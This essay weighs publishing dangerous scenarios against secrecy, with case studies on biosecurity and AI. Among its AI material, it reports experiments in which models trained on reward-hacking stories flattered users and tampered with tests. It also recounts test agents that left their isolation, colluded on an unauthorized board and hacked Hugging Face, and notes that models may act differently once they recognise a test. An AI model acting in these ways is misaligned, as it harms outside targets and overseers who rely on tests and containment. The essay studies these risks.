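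Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. Skeptics reasonably ask about the hardest steps, since those are the ones they doubt, so their questions tend to lead toward the information most dangerous to publish.

Excessive caution can also do harm. In 2013 researchers announced that they had found a new form of a known toxin, which existing treatments apparently couldn't neutralize. They withheld a key piece of data to prevent misuse, which also limited how many other laboratories could work on a treatment. When some of those laboratories later obtained samples, they found that an existing treatment worked. The researchers had overestimated the danger, and open data would probably have exposed the mistake sooner.

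### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous idea may become public even if nearly everyone who knows it keeps quiet. Suppose 20 people independently think of the same idea, and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them publishes it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens too often even among people who all want the best for humanity. If any one of 20 people can act alone, the one who acts is the one with the most favorable estimate of the action's value, and the most favorable of 20 estimates is usually too favorable. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

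In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of publishing, with some random error, and publish if the estimate is above zero. If publishing would in fact do harm, and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so publication would be a clear mistake. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly favoring publication, and with only four people the idea is about as likely to be published as not.

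People who know they are in this position can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If the true values of such ideas also follow a bell curve, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for four people is 1 instead of zero. The chance that one of them makes the mistake above falls from about 50% to about 9%. The extra caution loses little, because somebody still publishes about 94% of the time if the true value is +1.

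Bostrom and colleagues also propose that the group vote and accept the result. Voting on whether to publish a secret is difficult, because the organizer has to find the others who know it, and asking around would spread it. In that case, they suggest that each person publish only if they think a majority of those who could publish would favor publishing.

The 64% figure assumes that the 20 people decide independently. If they had all read the same essays about secrecy and would all make the same choice, it could be as low as 5%. The curse can also work against openness. If 20 reviewers each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful paper, and one objection is enough to stop it, the paper has a 64% chance of being blocked.

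Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support restraint. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession and argues that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may be easier to remember, and that scholars in past ages were so deferential that a little recklessness helped. Even if people who acted alone have mostly done good, that would be weak evidence about publishing plans for mass killing, since one bad disclosure could outweigh many good ones.

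### The milk paper

After the attacks of 2001, scientific journals had to decide what to do with research that terrorists might use. The editors' *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) says that some information is too dangerous to publish, but that nobody can yet define such information. It adds that open publication also helps combat terrorism.

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper in which Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modeled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. The US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish it. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that health officials considered the study a blueprint for terrorists. Wein answered that publishing such weaknesses helps the government fix them and lets the public pressure officials who are slow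 to act. He saw no sign that the food industry or the government had begun to take deliberate attacks seriously.

The journal delayed the paper for four weeks, then published it on June 28, 2005, "as originally accepted," according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. Bruce Alberts, the president of the academy, defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), arguing that publishing this kind of analysis can make the country safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* quotes him as saying that the paper contained nothing important to a terrorist that wasn't already available online.

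Alberts's argument that the paper helps defenders is in tension with his argument that its facts were already online. If the paper told defenders something useful, it did so by collecting scattered facts and working out which ones mattered, and an attacker might find that work useful too. He could reply that a regulator with laboratories and inspectors may need only to know where to look, while a terrorist who knows this still has to obtain the materials. That would justify publication only if the materials are hard to obtain, which doesn't depend on whether the facts are online.

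The department lost the argument, but its spokesman pointed out to the news service HealthDay that it would have had to deal with any attack. An editor who believes in openness and doesn't bear the consequences may be too willing to publish. Officials have the opposite incentive, since people will blame them for an attack but probably not for a useful paper that never appears.

No such attack is known to have followed, but that is very weak evidence that the journal was right to publish. If publication had doubled the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of 20 years without an attack would have fallen only from 98% to 96%.

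### The H5N1 papers

The milk paper appeared two days before the first scheduled meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse. The board's hardest case came in 2011, when groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both papers reported that H5N1 avian influenza could become transmissible between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but the true death rate was disputed because doctors may have missed mild cases.

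In December 2011 the board's 23 members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out key details. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that researchers with a need to know would have received the missing parts separately. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Supporters of full publication replied that people monitoring the virus in nature needed to know which changes to look for.

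The board's advice wasn't binding, but the journals agreed to follow it. *Science* did so on the condition that the US government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In February, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12–6 for the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Both papers appeared within the next few months.

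The members now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp there was another reason. There was no good international way to pass the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that US policy since 1985 had generally allowed only open publication or classification. Classification was impractical because the work had been done outside secret facilities.

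The outcome is therefore poor evidence that full publication was safe. The board had preferred a compromise in December and gave it up partly because nobody would run it. Its reversal also shows how unstable such judgments can be, since the same experts reviewed the same experiments twice in about three months and reached opposite conclusions.

On March 29, 2012, the government announced that it would review certain research it funded at the proposal stage for possible misuse, because a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. People who write AI scenarios have no proposal stage at which their ideas could be reviewed, and often no editor, so anyone who thinks of a way AI could kill people can post it the same evening.

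### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. They argued that mirror bacteria could escape many of the natural defenses that control ordinary bacteria, and might do enormous damage to people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least ten years away, and asked researchers not to try to build them unless strong evidence of safety emerged. They also published their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages.

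Unlike in the milk case, the people most likely to create the danger were well-meaning scientists. Several of the 38 had themselves hoped to make mirror bacteria. Secrecy would have kept the warning from the people who most needed it, and they could then have created the danger by accident. Terrorists couldn't have used the report, since even the best laboratories couldn't yet make the bacteria.

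The report's length also mattered, because it let specialists in immunology, ecology and chemistry look for a step that fails. A two-page warning about an organism that doesn't exist would have been easy to dismiss. Some scientists have since objected that the danger is speculative, or that broad restrictions would hold back useful work on mirror-image molecules. They could make those objections in detail because they could read the full argument.

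Publishing the report may still turn out to have been a mistake. Lewis and colleagues advise considering how hazardous information will be in the future as well as today, and the report will still be available when the technology is cheaper. Publication also made it widely known that a large group of experts considers this exceptionally dangerous to build. Publishing was in effect a bet that ten years or more would be long enough to put controls in place.

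Of the three decisions, this one is the most similar to the debate over superintelligence, which also concerns something that doesn't exist yet and that well-meaning people want to build. But AI companies are under much more commercial pressure than university laboratories, so a convincing report would probably have less effect on them.

### Stories that AI systems learn from

AI scenarios may also carry a risk that reports about milk or influenza don't. Developers train language models on text that includes descriptions of AI systems deceiving people and seizing power. A model that learns from this text how an AI typically behaves may become more likely to behave that way. This would be a kind of template hazard, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information and fiction can have the same effect.

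In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on this. They wrote two sets of artificial documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. One set claimed that Anthropic's model, Claude, often does this, and the other claimed that it doesn't. Neither set explained how to do it. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, showed more deceptive reasoning, and occasionally tampered with the tests meant to check their work. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most serious of these behaviors.

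Cameron Tice and colleagues published a broader test in January 2026. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect in the other direction, cutting the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

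Both experiments suggest that what people write about AI can influence how models behave, but they don't show that publishing an extinction scenario makes AI more dangerous. The researchers used artificial documents in high concentrations, whereas a 10,000-word scenario would be a billionth of a 10-trillion-word training set. A famous scenario, though, would also appear in thousands of reviews, summaries and arguments. The models in the 2026 study were much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the answer a model picks in a test may differ from what it does with real tools and a long task.

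Developers could also deal with this hazard more easily than writers could. They can filter such documents out or add more accounts of AI systems that behave well, and the 2026 results suggest that adding these accounts would help a good deal. One author's silence would change almost nothing, because the training data already contains decades of novels and films about hostile machines. It would make more sense to ask developers to choose their training data carefully than to ask people to stop discussing the danger.

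### The case for openness

People who favor publishing scenarios argue that defenders need them, that attackers can often find the information anyway, and that a superintelligence wouldn't need human plans. A simple model shows when these arguments succeed. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker finds a dangerous route without help, and *d* the share of the harm that defenders could prevent if they knew about it. Suppose that publication informs everyone, and that without it the defenders do nothing. If *H* is the harm from an attack that meets no defense, the expected harm is *qH* without publication and (1 − *d*)*H* with it. Publishing is better if

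*q* + *d* > 1.

If attackers have a 70% chance of finding the route anyway and defenders could prevent half of the harm, the two figures add up to 1.2 and publication is better. If the attackers' chance is only 20%, they add up to 0.7 and silence is better.

For a superintelligence, *q* is close to 1 by definition. Hiding a scenario from it gains almost nothing, so even a weak defense would justify publication. But a human attacker or a less capable AI system might read the same scenario, and their *q* could be much lower. People can therefore consistently claim that a superintelligence would find methods no human can imagine and still refuse to publish the methods they have thought of. But the refusal only makes sense as protection against weaker attackers, and people who withhold scenarios should say so.

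To say that something is already public is to claim that *q* is high. That is often true, but Bostrom's attention hazard is a reason not to set *q* at 1 for every fact in a library. Supporters of openness add that almost nobody who reads a scenario could carry it out, but this is less reassuring when the audience is as large as Coxon's. If one in a million of his post's 150 million views came from someone willing and able to misuse a plan, that would be up to 150 people.

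The argument about defenders holds only if they act on warnings. Boyd cites the law professor Laura Donohue, who argues that citizens are entitled to know about weaknesses in their milk, water, bridges and hospitals, and that censorship would take the pressure off governments and companies. But he also describes a weakness in a federal licensing process that government auditors reported in 2003 and found still unfixed four years later. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone acts on a warning, the *d* in the first example falls from 50% to 25%, which brings the sum to 0.95 and makes staying silent slightly better than publishing.

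Defenders also don't need every kind of detail. Legislators can evaluate the precautions that Vermeer recommended, such as better pandemic surveillance, without instructions for an attack. The case for openness is therefore stronger for threat models and general scenarios, which give defenders most of what they need, than for the working details that would satisfy someone like Xing.

In the model, the best policy is to tell only the defenders, which reduces the expected harm to *q*(1 − *d*)*H*. With the figures from the first example, that is 35% of *H*, compared with 50% if everyone knows and 70% if nobody does. This assumes that the defenders can keep the secret and that somebody is willing to decide who the defenders are. No agency would take on that job in 2012.

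## How a danger can be checked without publishing the plan

Telling only the defenders leaves everyone else with a claim they can't check. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, met this problem in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He asked senior members why so many of them thought engineered diseases could end humanity, and they told him the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they show their evidence to a government health agency or the CIA instead, but they refused. One of them admitted to understanding why he couldn't believe them.

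That left him with what believers in the risk had published. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, examines the arguments of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Skeptics accept most of the facts Ord relies on, such as laboratory accidents and old weapons programs, but Ord gives some of the most important steps in his argument only a sentence or a rhetorical question. For instance, he suggests that states might develop a disease capable of ending humanity as a deterrent, and Thorstad answers that they already have nuclear weapons for that purpose. Thorstad also cites a thousand-page report on risky virus research, commissioned by the US government in 2014, whose worst case is 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. He wants "especially detailed and strong arguments" before he accepts a figure like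 Ord's.

Thorstad objects that nobody can assess a claim whose evidence is secret, and that the secrecy shouldn't make it more believable. A reader of Ord's book can't tell whether the missing evidence doesn't exist or was just left out. Saying that the details are too dangerous to share doesn't resolve this, because someone with a bad argument could say the same thing.

An expert's assurance that "I know a way, but I can't tell you" is evidence of a danger only if experts who are right say it more often than experts who are wrong. Suppose they say it 60% of the time when a risk is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, since honest people also overrate their own ideas. The assurance would then raise a 10% probability that the risk is real to 14%. If the expert shows the details to an independent reviewer who confirms 80% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones, a confirmation would raise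 the probability to 40%. Confirmation by a friendly reviewer, who confirms 80% of sound claims but 60% of unsound ones, would raise it only to 18%. These figures are invented to illustrate how the value of a private review depends on how often the reviewer would reject an unsound claim.

Thorstad says that most experts are deeply skeptical of risks as high as Ord's, but he cites the views of only a few groups of researchers, which don't establish what most experts think. He can reasonably refuse to raise his estimate on the basis of evidence he can't see. He shouldn't lower it much on the basis of silence either, because people who would withhold a workable route would be silent whether or not they had one.

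Readers can correct the public arguments in this dispute, but not the ones kept private. Thorstad argued that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 wouldn't cause one existential catastrophe. The day after his essay appeared on a forum, a reader pointed out that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier.

### The case for silence and what it costs

People who withhold the details can explain why in public. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, advise students on a biosecurity course not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. Somebody will rediscover and publicize it in ten years anyway, but publicizing it now would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, or 50% longer. They conclude that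 this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

That is right only if the 5% is the probability of a catastrophe. If it is a share of the total risk, as their wording suggests, the increase depends on the size of that total. With a total risk of 10%, the design contributes half a percentage point, and publicizing it adds a quarter of a point. This would still be a great deal of harm for one careless discussion, but it is a tenth of the figure they give.

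They also argue that defenders often don't need the details. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can quickly adapt would help against many different diseases, so knowing about a particular one might not change anybody's plans. They accept that it can be right to tell a few people who could develop countermeasures.

They also suggest a way to discuss a danger without explaining how anyone could create it. A group can imagine a disease and specify how easily it spreads and how many of the infected it kills, leaving out the biology. Outsiders can then work out whether hospitals would cope and whether isolated communities would survive. RAND took this approach when it calculated how many people a disease would leave alive. But the exercise doesn't show whether anyone could make such a disease, which is usually what skeptics doubt.

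Secrecy also weakens the group that practices it. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a forum post from inside effective altruism (EA), reports that newcomers to the field defer to senior members without knowing their reasons, and fixate on a few approved ideas. The post also quotes someone who had spoken to a professor sympathetic to EA ideas. The professor couldn't understand how EA members expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

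The post's example is a stockpile of high-quality respirators. Buying them for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year, before storage. Before spending this much, a government will want to know why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough, and the full answer may require the threat model that advocates won't reveal.

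One reply is that advocates should use the justification that is least dangerous to publish. Natural pandemics justify a stockpile of basic equipment, and laboratory accidents may justify developing better equipment. This is honest as long as the public reason is sufficient by itself. If it isn't, officials will sensibly buy only as much protection as that reason supports, and the advocates won't be able to explain why they want more.

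### Review behind closed doors

The independent evaluation Thorstad suggested would have helped with both problems, because only a few trusted people need to see the evidence. When the US biosecurity board wanted an arrangement like this for the influenza papers in 2012, no agency would run it. In 2025 the journal *Science* published a paper with such an arrangement.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check their orders for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wondered in late 2023 whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this safeguard. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with two of the DNA companies to test the software on a computer, and found that it couldn't reliably recognize some of the AI-altered designs. They told nobody outside a small group until the software's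 makers had improved it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the updates greatly improved detection.

Computer security specialists also repair newly discovered flaws before publishing them. The team still had to choose whom to tell during the repair. They reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be worth telling. Keeping the flaw secret from such people would have gained little, since they could easily have found it themselves.

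The method and the data remained sensitive even after the repair. Government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts disagreed about what to publish, and some urged full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the results. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the solution was to sort the material into tiers by hazard and give it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that requires confidentiality. Material can be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment so that the program can continue indefinitely.

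An outsider can learn from the published paper that there was a flaw, roughly what kind it was and that the software has improved. A qualified skeptic can apply for the rest and try to reproduce it, which is much more than Thorstad was offered. However, the committee gives access only to legitimate scientists doing relevant research, so a philosopher or a journalist would probably have to rely on someone else's judgment. One of the paper's main contributors, Tessa Alexanian, also works for IBBIS. Skeptics would have more confidence in a gatekeeper that had no part in the research, though this overlap doesn't mean the committee is biased.

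Nobody had made the proteins, so even readers with full access couldn't learn how serious the flaw had been. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues make this point in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, and they investigated the question in the laboratory using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Where a good stand-in exists, this is an attractive way to answer a skeptic like Xing, who asks whether a design would physically work, because the experimenters can publish the answer without making anything dangerous. But the stand-in has to resemble the real thing closely enough, and somebody with access to the restricted material may have to judge whether it does.

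Other proposals would apply the same approach to AI models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends setting a risk level for each tool and verifying the users of the riskier ones, who could work through a supervised online connection. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five levels of control for biological data, because a model's abilities depend on the data it learns from. Both proposals are mainly meant to prevent misuse, but a supervised connection would also let a skeptic test a worrying model without getting a copy of it.

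**Classified tests.** Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear risks. The agency's specialists can recognize a dangerous answer because they know the secrets it would reveal. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter developed with the agency had distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

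The public learns less from this than from the *Science* paper. It knows that competent people looked and what result the company chose to announce, but nobody without a clearance can see the questions or apply to repeat the test. If a model gives no dangerous answers, outsiders can't tell whether it refused, lacked the information or was never asked the right question. But the agency has no reason to flatter an AI company, and it would share the blame if it missed a real danger.

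Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to review this way, because a government that has built them employs people who know which steps work. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no agency has tested facts about what one could do. A closed committee could look for blocked steps in a secret scenario about superintelligence, but its members would be using the same kind of judgment as people who argue about the subject in public.

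### Testing one step at a time

Researchers can avoid much of the secrecy by testing the steps of a threat model separately. They can publish whether a system completed a step and how they measured this, without describing the whole plan or showing anyone how to carry it out.

Biology has had more of these tests than most fields, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the early studies often speculative and limited in rigor and transparency. Models at the time didn't seem to pose an immediate risk, and the paper called for better experiments to find out whether later ones might.

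*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, one with access to the internet and AI models and the other with the internet only. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together imitate a longer and more worrying procedure. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the central series of tasks (about four people out of 77), compared with 6.6% of the group without it (about five out of 76). The difference isn't statistically significant.

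This is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI having changed the success rate by anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, and a six-point rise would nearly double it. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on a task where 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the group without it. The trial didn't test newer models or people who already had laboratory training.

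More than half of each group could do one of the tasks, but only about one person in 17 completed the whole series. Anyone who had tested only that task and assumed the rest would go as well would have badly overestimated what the novices could do.

A hacking test gave a more worrying result. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it had built a simulated company computer network and asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to take it over. The attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt.

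With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and five independent attempts at 30% each would give about an 83% chance of at least one. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. At a company with a competent security team, one failed attempt might be enough for the team to shut the attacker out. The test is therefore strong evidence that such a model can take over a weakly defended network without help, but only slight evidence about well-defended ones.

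### What one result says about the whole route

If every step in a route is necessary and a system passes one of them, the new probability of the whole route is the old probability divided by the probability we had given that step. In the table, the rest of the route has a 10% chance once the tested step has succeeded.

| Chance given to the step before the test | Chance of the whole route before the test | After a clear pass | After a clear failure |
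|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 0% |

A person who already expected the system to pass a test learns almost nothing when it does, but someone who gave it only a 10% chance should now consider the whole route ten times as likely. Testers should therefore choose the steps that skeptics consider least likely, among those that can be tested safely. However many tests the system passes, the route can't be more likely than the remaining untested steps all succeeding.

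If the system fails the test, the chance falls to zero only for that route and that system, and only if the test never misses an ability the system has. Suppose the test misses it one time in five. Then a failure lowers a 50% probability for the step to about 17%, and the route in the middle row drops from 5% to about 1.7%. A test can miss an ability because the testers prompted the system badly or gave it too little time, or because the system recognized the test and held back. The result also stops applying when a developer releases a better model.

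Some steps are hard to test. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and collected nine reasons why biological attacks are so rare. She concludes that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than people think. If there are several separate obstacles, a model that removes one leaves the others in place, though fewer may remain overall.

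Tests have so far done little to end the disagreement. Ho and Berg, in *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk*, observe that models soon reach the top of the published benchmarks, and that it is unclear what this means for the actual risk. They add that existing evaluations don't fully answer the most skeptical people. A perfect score on a written test won't persuade someone who doubts that book knowledge matters in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues was more useful to both sides because it tested that doubt directly.

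### What the break-in at Hugging Face added

Real-world incidents provide evidence without an artificial test, but there are few to learn from. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the gravest warnings about AI and biology rest on limited evidence because no AI-enabled attack on the scale people fear has happened. But there is now a well-documented case of AI systems hacking a target that nobody had instructed them to attack.

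Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, and moved to contain them. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report, and so did METR and the research group Redwood Research, which had investigated separately. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

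Before July, a skeptic could reasonably doubt that AI agents would attack an outside organization without instructions, or that hundreds of them would cooperate in something their developer hadn't planned. Those doubts are now very hard to maintain. METR also examined what the agents had written, so outsiders don't have to rely only on the company whose agents were at fault. This combination of a real incident and restricted review is much better evidence than a warning from a researcher who can't give details.

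It is weaker evidence of how AI systems behave elsewhere. The agents were in the middle of a hacking test, so breaking into another computer was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent doing a company's bookkeeping. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to harm anyone. They were trying to understand their test better, which is a clear but fairly minor case of misalignment.

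The July incidents are therefore still very far from extinction. Of the four things that Vermeer's team at RAND thought an AI would need, the agents showed at most a small part of one, the ability to win human help while hiding its actions. They ran on computers whose owners could switch them off. Someone who had put the chance of extinction by such a route at 0.1%, and the chance that agents would ever do something like this at only 20%, should now raise the first estimate to 0.5%. Someone who had expected such incidents all along has hardly any reason to change their estimate.

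The case also offers a little evidence on whether people would notice a problem and act in time, which matters to the argument about checkpoints. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the likely cause, which is a long time if the next group of agents is faster or has worse aims. But it did find out, and in August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. People can count only the incidents they discover, so a record without any would be reassuring only if somebody was looking carefully.

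### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the closest thing to a shared public assessment of the dispute as a whole. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control. The report concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others think the chance is small but deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

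This predates the July attack and the strongest models of 2026, so it doesn't cover either. The attack doesn't contradict it, though. The agents left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in, but OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and used it.

The report also finds that models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use and may behave differently when they recognize one, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests. In the example above, the test missed an ability one time in five. If a more capable model could make it miss four times in five, the model's failing the test would lower the 50% probability for the step only to about 44%. Tests might then provide the least evidence about the most capable systems, for which a reassuring result would matter most.

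### Scenarios that only a regulator reads

Restricted review works only if people with a worrying scenario agree to show it to someone, and the people Thorstad asked did not. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, instead commits developers of the most capable models to write scenarios themselves.

A company that signs the relevant chapter must identify its model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society, and develop scenarios for each one. It must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company uses the scenarios to decide what to measure and which safeguards it needs, and reports on its assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. If the public needs information to assess or reduce the risks, the company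 also publishes a summary. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

So under the code a company has to answer "How, exactly?", but it doesn't have to answer in public. The rule also gives the work to the developers, who know the system best and can look at their own test results. A critic outside the company would have to guess what an unreleased model can do.

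The public knows that signatories have promised to write scenarios and that a regulator can question them, but not whether the scenarios are any good. The code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios with an appropriate level of detail, which leaves much to the company's judgment. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose scenarios that its safeguards can handle. The code also calls for independent evaluators to take part in many cases, which should make that kind of selection harder.

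The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The EU's AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to show in some other way that they have done so.

The value of the AI Office's review, like that of any private review, depends on whether it ever rejects anything. The Office could let outsiders judge this without revealing any scenarios by publishing how many it received, how many it sent back, and whether the usual fault was a missing risk, an untested step or a safeguard that nobody had tried to defeat. If it never sent any back, outsiders would have about as little reason to trust its approval as the friendly reviewer's.
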